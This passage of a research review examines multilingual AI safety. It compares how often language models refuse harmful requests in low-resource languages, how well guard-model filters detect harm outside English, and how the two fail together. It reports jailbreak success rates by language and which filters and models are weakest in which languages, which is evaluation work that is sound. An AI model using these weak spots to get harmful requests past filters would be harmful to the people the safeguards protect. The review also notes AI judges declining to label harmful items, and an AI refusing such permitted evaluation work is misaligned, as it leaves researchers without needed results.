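All four models refuse much less often in Somali than in English. However, Llama and Gemma give harmful answers only somewhat more often in Somali, Qwen gives them equally often in both languages, and Aya gives them more often in English. The count of 30 harmful Somali answers also overstates the danger, because only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Gemma replied helpfully to 32% of 50 harmless Somali requests, and the other three models to 2% or fewer.

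This evidence covers only one language and 100 requests, one person checked the labels, and three of the models ran in compressed versions that may have hurt their Somali. Still, it suggests a large part of the drop reported by Aziz and colleagues comes from models losing competence rather than giving more harmful help. This may also explain some of Qwen's failures in Amharic, since a model that cannot write coherent Amharic may not produce a recognisable refusal however strong the signal. Aziz and colleagues did not count garbled replies separately, so the share of failures they account for is unknown.

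*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer using retrieved web pages. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, partly because the models failed to produce usable text. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that a weak reply can also be mistaken for a refusal.

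Scoring does not explain the reversal in Grok, however. Zhang and colleagues searched its replies for signs that it had not understood the request, and removing those replies changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The unsafe rate in English was still at least six points higher than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. They do not know why, but suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Neither they nor Aziz and colleagues ran the other study's models, so nobody has measured how much each difference between the two studies contributes.

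### Which languages are weak for which models?

Small open models from 2024 refuse less often in low-resource languages. Refusal rates are among the lowest in Amharic for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in Burmese for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma refuses most often of the three, but it may be a greater concern in practice because it writes these languages well enough to give usable answers.

OpenAI's older small models are also weaker in several low-resource languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, which fits Zhang and colleagues' results for Swahili and Javanese. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded at nearly the same rate in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *LSR* (2026) reports a larger drop, from about 90% refusals in English to between 35% and 55% in four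 West African languages, but it measures refusals rather than successful attacks, and its figures may include the same kind of unclear replies.

Grok 4 and DeepSeek's chat model appear to refuse less in English, at least on MultiJail. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) offers some support for this in DeepSeek's case. It compares English alone with a set of four languages that includes English, and two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the full set, on a scale where 1 is perfectly safe. The newer Grok 4.3 scored the same on both. Llama-3.3-70B has no consistent weak language. It was weakest in English in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, but attacks on it succeeded 15 percentage points more often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English.

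Among open models, Olmo-3.1 and the first Apertus models are weaker outside English, while Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B show almost no difference across up to 60 languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in all four languages on *AIR-BENCH Live*, so that test can't show whether either model is weaker in some languages than in others.

The effect of a filter that is weaker in Swahili than in English therefore depends on the model behind it. If the model is also weaker in Swahili, as GPT-4.1-mini is, joint failures would be more common than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. With Qwen3.5-27B, they would be about as common as multiplying the rates suggests, and with Grok 4 they could be rarer.

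## How well do safety filters work outside English?

The calculation also depends on how often the filter itself misses harm in each language. Developers now offer filters for as many as 119 languages, but they publish separate results for only some of them. Several common tests can also make a filter look better or worse than it is.

### Current filters and their training data

A guard model's ability in a language comes partly from the general language model it is built on and partly from any safety training examples in that language.

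The table compares five families of guard model. The scores come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), so the developer of one of these families did the testing. The test, RTP-LX, measures how well a filter tells toxic prompts from harmless ones. F1, given out of 100, is high only if a filter has both high recall and high precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The last column averages scores for 30 languages other than the ten that the Qwen Team lists separately.

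| Guard model | Underlying model | Languages claimed | Non-English safety examples | F1, English | F1, 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 4** (Meta) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 8 | Expert-written and machine- or human-translated | 37.6 | 42.7 |
| **ShieldGemma 27B** (Google) | Gemma | English | Apparently none | 76.1 | 58.2 |
| **PolyGuard** | Qwen2.5-7B (another version uses Ministral-8B) | 17 | Mostly machine-translated, some real conversations | 91.2 | 78.6 |
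| **Qwen3Guard 8B** (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 119 | Largely machine-translated, including synthetic examples | 92.1 | 83.9 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** (OpenAI) | gpt-oss, 20B or 120B | None listed | Not disclosed | – | – |

The details for Llama Guard 4 come from Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card on Hugging Face. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, also covers eight languages and is built on Llama 3.1, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card. ShieldGemma appears to have been trained on safety examples only in English, according to *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025).

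In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained their filter on 1.91 million examples, of which about 1.47 million were machine-translated from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and 0.43 million came from real conversations with chatbots. Almost half of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million safety examples are in Chinese or English, and the Qwen Team used its own translation system to add 15 more languages. For most of the 119 languages it is claimed to cover, the filter has to rely on what its underlying model, Qwen3, learned in general training. *CREST* (2025) describes a smaller classifier meant for 100 languages but trained on translations into only 13.

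A high English score doesn't show that a safety filter works well in other languages. In the Qwen Team's test, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 had the best English score (95.4) and the worst average across the 30 other languages (35.7). The next version covers nine languages, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview*.

Llama Guard 4's higher score outside English is misleading too. RTP-LX includes insults and subtle slights that Meta's policy doesn't clearly cover, so the filter scores poorly in every language. A test of chatbot responses suits the filter better, and on that test its F1 was 66.4 in English and 55.3 in Spanish, one of the eight languages it supports.

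### What do the multilingual tests measure?

The tests that developers cite for multilingual performance measure quite different things.

| Test | What the filter has to judge | Origin of the non-English items | Includes harmless items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RTP-LX** | Whether a prompt is toxic | Human translation or rewriting | Yes |
| **PolyGuardPrompts** | Whether a request or response is harmful | Translation by GPT-4o | Yes |
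| **MultiJail** | Whether a request is harmful | Translation by native speakers | Not intentionally |
| **XSafety** | Whether a request is harmful | Machine translation with human checks | Not intentionally |
| **Aya Red-teaming** | Whether a request is harmful, often in a local context | Written in each language | Not intentionally |
| **Multilingual HateCheck** | Whether a statement is hateful | Native speakers wrote or checked it | Yes |
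| **MMMLU** | Nothing about safety: it consists of general-knowledge questions | Professional translation | Not applicable |

In its *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025) of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI includes only one multilingual test, a set of exam questions called MMMLU. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller filter answered 81.9% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 63.5% in Swahili and 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these figures do not directly measure classification. The filter's low score in Yoruba probably means that it also classifies Yoruba text poorly, but it may fail to recognise harmful content even in languages where it scores well.

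In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models trained to choose between fixed options, such as safe and unsafe, and to give a probability for each. Accuracy was 13 points lower in Swahili than in English on knowledge questions, and 37 points lower on judging toxicity. Accuracy at sorting texts by topic hardly fell in any language. These models are not dedicated safety filters, but the results suggest that a model can identify a text's topic without detecting that the text is toxic.

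MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming were meant to contain only harmful requests, so they can be used to measure a filter's recall but not its false-positive rate. F1 partly accounts for false positives, but a filter that flags too much can still score well. If 80 of 100 test items are harmful, a filter that flags all 100 has an F1 of 89.

A filter can officially support a language and still miss most toxic text in it. Kumar and colleagues ran several filters on toxic Thai tweets. Llama Guard 3, which supports Thai, caught 11.5% of them, compared with 40% of a set of toxic English texts. PolyGuard caught 46% of the Thai tweets and 85% of the English texts. The two sets contain different texts, so language may not explain the whole difference, and much of the text in both sets may fall outside Llama Guard's policy.

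Most of these figures concern prompts. For replies, *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guard models' verdicts with human judgments, using replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. The better guard model agreed with the annotators on every Korean reply but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. With so few replies, the true Swahili figure could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. Some of the disagreement may also come from translation, because the annotators read the Swahili replies in Korean.

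### Five systems against native speakers

A score of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do on the same items. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) therefore used native speakers as the standard in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open systems in eleven languages: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard.

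The statements came from HateCheck and its multilingual version. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to criticise it, or used a swear word for emphasis. A system that relies on alarming words will do badly on both.

For each system and language, Sabadin and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the system ranked hateful statements above harmless ones. They compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements. The two measures are equal for a yes-or-no decision. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because AUROC takes the whole ranking into account, while the people had to commit to one answer. A system counted as worse than the native speakers only if the entire 95% confidence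 interval for the difference was in the speakers' favour.

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell short by 0.06 to 0.55. The keyword list did no better than chance, and the toxicity classifier did only slightly better. The table shows results for the three guard models in six of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
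| **English** | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| **Dutch** | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **French** | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| **Polish** | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| **Arabic** | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| **Hindi in Latin letters** | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The four exceptions are PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French. The French result reflects a low standard, since the annotators themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French statements hateful. The English standard is unusually high because the test set kept only statements on which most annotators agreed. Without English, 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still fall short.

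The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, where the average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They were hardly better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although PolyGuard's developers trained it on both. The AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

The comparison involves only three guard models, two of them from the same family. The gap between languages can also be expected to widen somewhat when a weak filter improves, because a filter that is close to chance in every language can't have a large gap. But this doesn't explain why two languages gained almost nothing.

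A gap between a filter's best and worst languages can also arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, the average gap would be 9.2 points in a test with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. They therefore compared each gap they measured with the one expected by chance. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected. Its gap in false positives was 11.2 points, slightly less than expected.

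The experiment tested the guard models on hate speech, although their main job is to judge requests to a chatbot. The statements also follow templates, with only about 20 per language for the hateful ones. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and they favour the kind of approach the company uses. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the results probably understate the gap for low-resource languages, such as the African languages used to test models and filters together.

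### Why false positives and misses belong together

People often type Hindi in Latin letters online, and the Hindi statements in this test use that form. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless and 1,000 hateful messages like the ones in the test, in both English and romanised Hindi. At the rates that Sabadin and colleagues measured, the large Qwen3Guard would make these errors:

| | English | Romanised Hindi |
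|---|---|---|
| **Harmless messages flagged** | 262 | 199 |
| **Hateful messages missed** | 86 | 771 |

The filter misses nine times as much hate in Hindi as in English, but it also produces slightly fewer false positives in Hindi, so a company that looked only at false positives would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers slightly better. Both differences probably arise because the filter seldom detects anything to flag in a form of writing it handles poorly. The keyword list is the extreme case. Its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so it flagged nothing, which meant it produced no false positives but missed every hateful statement.

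Miss rates alone are just as misleading, because PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of the hateful statements in English but flagged 60.7% of the harmless ones. The two error rates also don't always trade off against each other. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless statements, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, more than in any language except romanised Hindi.

Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 show the same pattern on chatbot responses. Recall falls from 69% in English to 43% on average across seven other languages. The false-positive rate also falls, from 11% to 3%, so that measure alone would make the filter look better outside English. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual guard models, reports recall, the false-positive rate and F1 together, so readers can see which kind of error a filter makes.

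### Faults in the test sets

Vajjala tested five filters in July 2025: OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma, a small version of Llama Guard 3 and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian. The prompts came from MultiJail, XSafety, Aya Red-teaming and RTP-LX, and covered 18 languages.

Every filter's performance varied widely between languages. The smaller Granite Guardian, for example, flagged a question about arson in English but labelled it safe in Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. The two Granite filters were still the most consistent, perhaps because their underlying model handles other languages better. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service did poorly partly because their policies cover fewer kinds of harm. A filter without a category for fraud will miss fraud however well it handles the language.

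Vajjala also used RTP-LX to test the two Granite filters on harmless prompts, and both flagged many of them. The gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was largest in lower-resource languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Their good recall elsewhere may therefore come partly from flagging too many prompts in general.

The tests also have labeling problems. MultiJail labels the questions "Who are the people getting married?" and "What are the duties of a good wife?" as harmful, and XSafety does the same with a question about whether using a phone for a long time damages eyesight. Other questions are harmful only in some contexts, or only if the model gives a bad answer. When a filter lets such a prompt through, the test counts a miss even though the filter classified it correctly.

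Vajjala gives examples of these errors but doesn't estimate how common they are. If one in ten prompts labeled harmful were harmless, a perfect filter would have a measured recall of 90%, and a filter that flags everything would have 100%. A translated test has the same mislabeled prompts in every language, so they would lower a perfect filter's score equally in each. But a filter that flags too many harmless prompts in Swahili and not in English would appear to have better recall in Swahili.

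Even careful labels are uncertain. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each item in a sample of PolyGuard's data. The annotators' agreement about which items were harmful was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The filters in Vajjala's study were mostly small, compressed models that ran on a laptop, so larger versions might do better. The faults in the test sets affect filters of any size.

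### How translation distorts the results

Translated tests make languages easier to compare, but the translation itself can raise or lower a filter's score.

Language models tend to produce translations that stay close to the English, and such text may be easier for other models than what a person would write. Du and colleagues tested this by giving 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 87.1% with the language model's translations and 81.2% with the human ones. The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. A company that tests its filter on such translations could therefore overestimate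 how well the filter works on what real users write.

This experiment did not include safety questions, but Du and colleagues' safety results may reflect the same effect. Their models lost less accuracy on PolyGuardPrompts in Swahili than in French or Spanish, the opposite of what we would expect from the amount of training text in each language. This is probably because the French and Spanish versions came from Kumar and colleagues, while Du and colleagues produced the Swahili version with a language model. Kumar and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, so the effect seems to depend on which translator a test uses and how.

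Accuracy can also look too high if the training and test data come from the same source. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard only on translations of WildGuardMix and another only on real conversations. On PolyGuardPrompts, which also consists of translations from WildGuardMix, the average F1 was 85.0 for the first version and 64.7 for the second. On a group of other multilingual tests, both scored about 74.6.

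*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing its filter on PolyGuardPrompts after training it on translations of a separate set of English examples. But both datasets started in English, so neither is likely to include many harms that people describe differently elsewhere. Neuwinger and colleagues' results with local names and events suggest that this omission matters.

Poor translation can instead make a filter look less accurate than it is when it removes the harm from a request, as in the Bengali car question that Zhang and colleagues found. A filter would be right to let that question through, but the test would count it as a miss. Kumar and colleagues' annotators checked 50 items per language and found that translation rarely changed whether an item was harmful, so this problem is probably small in their data.

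### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold?

A filter can miss harm in a language because its threshold is too high for that language or because it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the filter flags requests that score above 0.6, and harmful requests in English score around 0.9 and harmless ones around 0.2. If harmful requests in Thai score around 0.5 and harmless ones around 0.1, the filter misses nearly all the harm, even though it ranks the requests correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for Thai would solve the problem. If both kinds of request score around 0.3 in Swahili, no threshold can separate them, and the filter needs more training on Swahili.

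AUROC measures how well a filter ranks harmful responses above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. Recall and the false-positive rate at a single threshold give a rough estimate of it if we assume that the scores of harmful and harmless responses follow bell curves of the same width. Llama Guard 4's English figures (69% recall, 11% false positives) then imply an AUROC of about 0.89, and so do its figures for other languages (43% and 3%). On this assumption, the filter ranks harm about equally well in English and in the other languages, and a threshold that allowed 11% false positives outside English would raise recall there to about 68%. Because the non-English figures are averages, the ranking could still be poor in some languages.

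Qwen3Guard's results also point to a misplaced threshold. It has a middle label, "controversial", which a company can treat as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). On RTP-LX, switching from strict to loose reduces the 8B version's F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. Many toxic Arabic prompts therefore seem to get the middle label where English ones would get "unsafe". This resembles Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced weaker signals inside the guarded model. However, Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard, on the strict setting, flagged between 78% and 85% of the harmless statements in ten of the eleven languages.

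The toxicity classifier in the same study had both problems. Its typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of the French hate and flagged 58% of the harmless Portuguese statements. Separate thresholds would balance the two kinds of error, but with an AUROC of 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, the classifier would still make many mistakes in both. For the guard models in romanised Hindi, where the AUROC is 0.54, changing the threshold would mostly exchange misses for false positives.

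Adjusting a threshold takes fairly little labelled data. Du and colleagues set a threshold for each of their 25 models so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were correct. With the same thresholds, only 90% of accepted answers were correct in Tamil, doubling the error rate. Resetting the thresholds with 200 labelled examples per language brought the average across languages back to 94.7%, and 500 examples brought it to 94.9%. But the models then left more questions unanswered. They accepted only 60% of their answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English, because their confidence was also a poorer guide to which Tamil answers were right. A company that reset a filter's threshold this way would have to send many more Tamil messages to a slower check or a human reviewer.

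Better ranking requires further training or a different underlying model. All eight of Du and colleagues' models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Qwen3.8 was already weak in Tamil before anyone trained it for these tasks. So was Qwen3.5, which lost 16.3 points in its original form, but two published models built on it lost only 4.6 on average. Further training can therefore sometimes correct a model's weakness in a language, although Du and colleagues' own attempts with Qwen3.5 recovered much less.

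## Do model and filter fail in the same languages and on the same requests?

A model and its filter can both be weak in Swahili without failing on the same Swahili requests. Being weak in the same languages and failing on the same requests are separate claims, and they need different evidence. Littlewood and Miller's covariance, which measures how far joint failures exceed the number expected under independence, splits in the same way:

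covariance = covariance of the two failure rates across languages + average covariance within each language

In the earlier two-language example, the second term was zero, so the whole excess came from the first. Calculating the first term requires only the model's and the filter's failure rates in each language, on comparable requests. Calculating the second requires the model's and the filter's results on each request. Studies up to late 2026 provide some of the evidence for the first term, but none appears to have published the second term for any language other than English.

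### Four cases of understanding

Whether a shared weakness does harm depends on what each safeguard understands.

| | Filter recognises the harm | Filter does not recognise the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can give useful help** | The filter can block whatever the model wrongly answers. | A usable harmful answer can reach the user. |
| **Model cannot give useful help** | The filter blocks a request that would have produced nothing useful. | The request gets through, but the reply does little harm. |

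The top-right case is the dangerous one. A company can create it just by replacing a model that could not understand Amharic with one that can.

Neuwinger and colleagues' results for individual languages fit this pattern. Olmo-3.1-32B answered 4.1% of harmful requests in English and 17.6% in Albanian, but only 3.9% in Amharic, with results pooled across several wordings. The Amharic figure may be low because the model was unable to answer, rather than because it was cautious.

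A model can understand a language to varying degrees. It may follow a request in a language it writes badly and reply in English, which is just as useful to anyone with a translation tool. *SEALGuard* (2025) gives the example of a harmful prompt that a filter blocks in English but lets through in Lao. The danger then depends on how well the model behind the filter can answer in Lao.

### Filters and models on one African dataset

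*AfriGuard*, from October 2026, comes closest to placing real systems in these four cases, because it tests filters and models on the same dataset. The dataset covers English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each of several hundred local scenarios per language, xAI's Grok 3 wrote two harmless and two harmful requests in English. Because each scenario has both kinds, a filter can't do well just by flagging sensitive subjects. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected their machine translations. The test set has about 1,000 requests per language.

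Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1 or less in the African languages. The score averages performance on harmful and harmless requests, and a filter that guessed at random would get about 50. ShieldGemma 9B scored 53.1, and the 27B version scored lower. Guard models that did well in English often dropped the most in the African languages, partly because those already close to random guessing in English couldn't drop much further.

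General-purpose models were much better at the same task. A 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 adapted to African languages scored 90.6, so the harm must be recognisable in the translated text. Most closed models also did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English.

Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. Only missed harmful requests can contribute to joint failures.

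The researchers gave every system the same general instructions to answer "safe" or "unsafe", so the guard models may have been working outside the format they were trained on, which could lower their scores in every language. The requests seem clear-cut, since all three annotators agreed on 98.8% of the labels after a second look at the languages with low agreement. Requests that only hint at their aim, like Karne's, would probably be harder to classify.

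### Poor replies that pass for refusals

AfriGuard then had GPT-5.6 Sol score the models' replies for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
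| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| **AfriqueQwen3.5 9B** | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety mark measures more than how often a model gives harmful help. Unnecessary refusals of harmless requests also lose points, and the judge gave low marks to replies that were harmless only because they were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. *AfriGuard* calls such replies "incidental non-assistance" and reports that they were frequent in the African languages. Llama 3.1 8B's mark of 32.2 therefore does not mean that it gave harmful help two thirds of the time.

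Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 8.4 for language quality, probably belongs mostly in the bottom row of the four cases. GPT-5.6 Luna writes these languages well and handles the risks well, so a filter has little left to catch. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.6 Flash are more worrying because they write well enough to be useful but are somewhat less safe outside English. Paired with a filter such as Llama Guard, they could produce the dangerous case.

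Human reviewers accepted at least 87% of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. But they were checking existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

Other judges were unusable. In trials, Claude Fable 5 failed or declined to judge 71% of harmful items in the African languages and 63% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed or declined to judge 36% in the African languages and 5% in English. A study that dropped those items would lose more of its African-language data than its English data, and the lost items would probably not be a random sample.

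### Small filters trained on the data

The team also trained a 270-million-parameter filter on the AfriGuard data and an English extension of it. They describe it as competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is about 30 times larger, but ShieldGemma scored only 53.1, so matching it would be a modest achievement. The small filter still did better in English than in the African languages. Its training and test requests came from the same process, so it may do worse on requests people actually write.

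A second small model, which detects refusals, scored above 90 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector stayed below 70. But in the data, every harmful request comes with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful reply, so the detector could score well by classifying only the request. In a study of joint failure, it might then record an answered harmful request as refused and so miss a case where the model failed.

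Training the guarded models themselves on the data had mixed results. Tiny Aya Earth's safety score in the African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7, and its language score rose from 35.3 to 47.3. Training a 4-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen3.5 on plain examples raised its safety score from 50.5 to 73.9, but the score fell to 38.5 when the examples also required the model to state a safety label and category first.

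*AfriGuard* supports the claim that many filters and models are weaker in the same group of languages. It scores the filters and the models' replies separately, so it can't show whether filters and models fail on the same requests.

### When a model neither helps nor refuses

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) measured in *TukaBench* how often models misunderstand harmful requests instead of refusing them. They sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and up to seven African languages, but did not test a filter. They sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither help nor refuse.

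On average, the refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% across six African languages, while deflections rose by 14.0 points and harmful answers by only 1.4. Deflections also became more common on harmless requests. GPT-4o, for example, deflected 13% of them in English and 39% in Amharic, which suggests poor understanding rather than caution.

The small average increase in harmful answers combines two opposite results. Across the nine models with published figures for each type of request, harmful answers to a standard English test rose from 5.8% in English to 15.3% when the researchers translated it into the African languages. On requests that people in Nigeria wrote for the study, the rate fell slightly, from 22.5% in English to 20.1%. The researchers had removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which favored requests that are hard specifically in English. The translated test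 is therefore the fairer comparison between languages, and on that test some models gave considerably more harmful answers in the African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 2% to 32%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 1% to 3%.

Native speakers also labelled five models' replies to the same 50 requests in six of the languages. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1, the study's automated judge, gave the same label.

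| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swahili** | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| **Hausa** | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| **Chichewa** | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| **Yoruba** | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| **Igbo** | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| **Amharic** | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

The models refused harmful requests least often in Amharic, but they also gave the fewest harmful answers in Amharic of the six languages. They gave the most in Hausa, which they understood about as well as Swahili but refused less often. A filter that misses half of the harmful requests in both Hausa and Amharic would probably let through about twice as many harmful answers in Hausa. With only 50 requests per language, the exact order is uncertain, but the difference between Hausa and Amharic is large.

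When a model understands a language better, its deflections can turn into either refusals or harmful answers. On the African-written requests in Amharic, deflections fell from 50.1% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with Grok-4.3. Harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%, but refusals rose much more, from 36.7% to 54.2%. When requests mixed an African language with English, GPT-4o deflected fewer of them and also gave slightly fewer harmful answers. An upgraded model does not necessarily become more dangerous in a language it has just learned to follow, but the filter's misses in that language matter more after the upgrade.

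### The nearest thing to a joint measurement

An earlier study, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), ran a filter and a model together on requests in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote or checked every item.

The filters did worse outside English. Llama Guard 3's F1 on translated requests fell from 84.1 in English to 69.2 in Burmese while its false-positive rate stayed almost the same, which implies that recall fell from roughly 80% to a little under 60%. Most of the models also gave fewer safe responses in the Southeast Asian languages. Llama-3.1-70B's rate of safe responses fell from 90.9% to 83.6%, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed (98.9% and 98.4%) and Gemma-3-27B's improved slightly. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama Guard 3 therefore seem to be weaker in the same group of languages.

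Tasawong and colleagues then put the filter in front of the model. Llama-3.1-70B alone gave unsafe responses 14.6% of the time. With Llama Guard 3 blocking requests, the rate fell to 5.0%, and with a perfect filter that used the human labels, it fell to 4.4%. (Some of the remaining unsafe responses were to harmless requests.) Llama Guard 3 achieved about 94% of the possible reduction, even though it misses at least a fifth of harmful requests. Taken at face value, this means it caught almost all the requests that the model would have answered unsafely, so the failures of the model and filter would be negatively correlated.

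The result is hard to trust, because Llama Guard 3 also judged the responses in part of the test. If it fails to recognise a kind of harm in Burmese, it may pass the request and then mark the harmful answer as safe, so the joint failure would not be counted. The researchers used other judges for the parts on local culture, but they do not break down the combined results by language.

Another of their results avoids this problem, because people labelled both the requests and the responses. In pairs where both were harmful, Llama Guard 3 missed 29% of the requests and 41% of the responses. It missed both in 25% of these pairs, about twice the 12% expected if the misses were independent. When the input check missed a request, an output check by the same guard model therefore seldom caught the response. The responses came from existing datasets and from GPT-4o, not from one guarded model, and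 this result is not broken down by language either.

In English, counting the harmful prompts that get past both model and filter is simple enough that small teams do it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, sent 720 harmful prompts from two public English test sets to a small Qwen2.5 model. It answered 527 without a filter and 17 with an input filter called Jev. If the model would have answered the same prompts both times, the filter missed about 3% of the prompts the model answered. This is an easy test because most of the prompts came from AdvBench, whose requests are blunt, but the same procedure would work in Hausa.

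### What separate rates can establish

Even without a joint count, the two failure rates put limits on the rate of joint failure. If the model answers a share p of harmful requests and the filter misses a share q of the same requests, then:

- the lowest possible joint failure rate is p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative
- the highest possible rate is the smaller of p and q

Suppose the model answers 56.1% of requests (p) and the filter misses 60% (q), so it catches 40%. If the model would have answered every request the filter catches, both fail on 16.1% of requests. If the filter misses everything the model answers, both fail on 56.1%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 33.7%. The filter's miss rate on answered requests could therefore be anything from 29% to 100%.

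The 60% is assumed. The 56.1% is the average share of harmful requests in low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues' three small models did not refuse. It includes garbled replies, so it overstates the share of requests the models answered.

These limits are most useful when both safeguards fail often, but they provide very little information when both failure rates are low. In the earlier test set of 1,000 requests, for example, they allowed anything from zero to 100 joint failures.

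Separate rates for smaller groups of requests can narrow the range. For example, the requests above might fall into two equal groups. In the first, the model answers 90% and the filter misses 90%, so joint failure is between 80% and 90%. In the second, the rates are 22.2% and 30%, so joint failure is between zero and 22.2%. The overall rates are still 56.1% and 60%, but the overall range for joint failure is now 40% to 56.1%. Publishing both failure rates for each language and type of harm could therefore narrow the range, even without a count for individual requests.

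These comparisons require both rates to come from the same requests. Multiplying a model's failure rate from *TukaBench* by a filter's miss rate from *AfriGuard* would not give a reliable joint failure rate. A filter that misses 60% of one set of Yoruba requests might miss 10% or 90% of another, depending on the subjects, the wording and the translation. The two studies also define harm differently. If we don't know the filter's miss rate on the requests the model received, the joint failure rate could be anything from zero to the model's own failure rate, the same range we would have with no filter data at all.

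### The measurement that is missing

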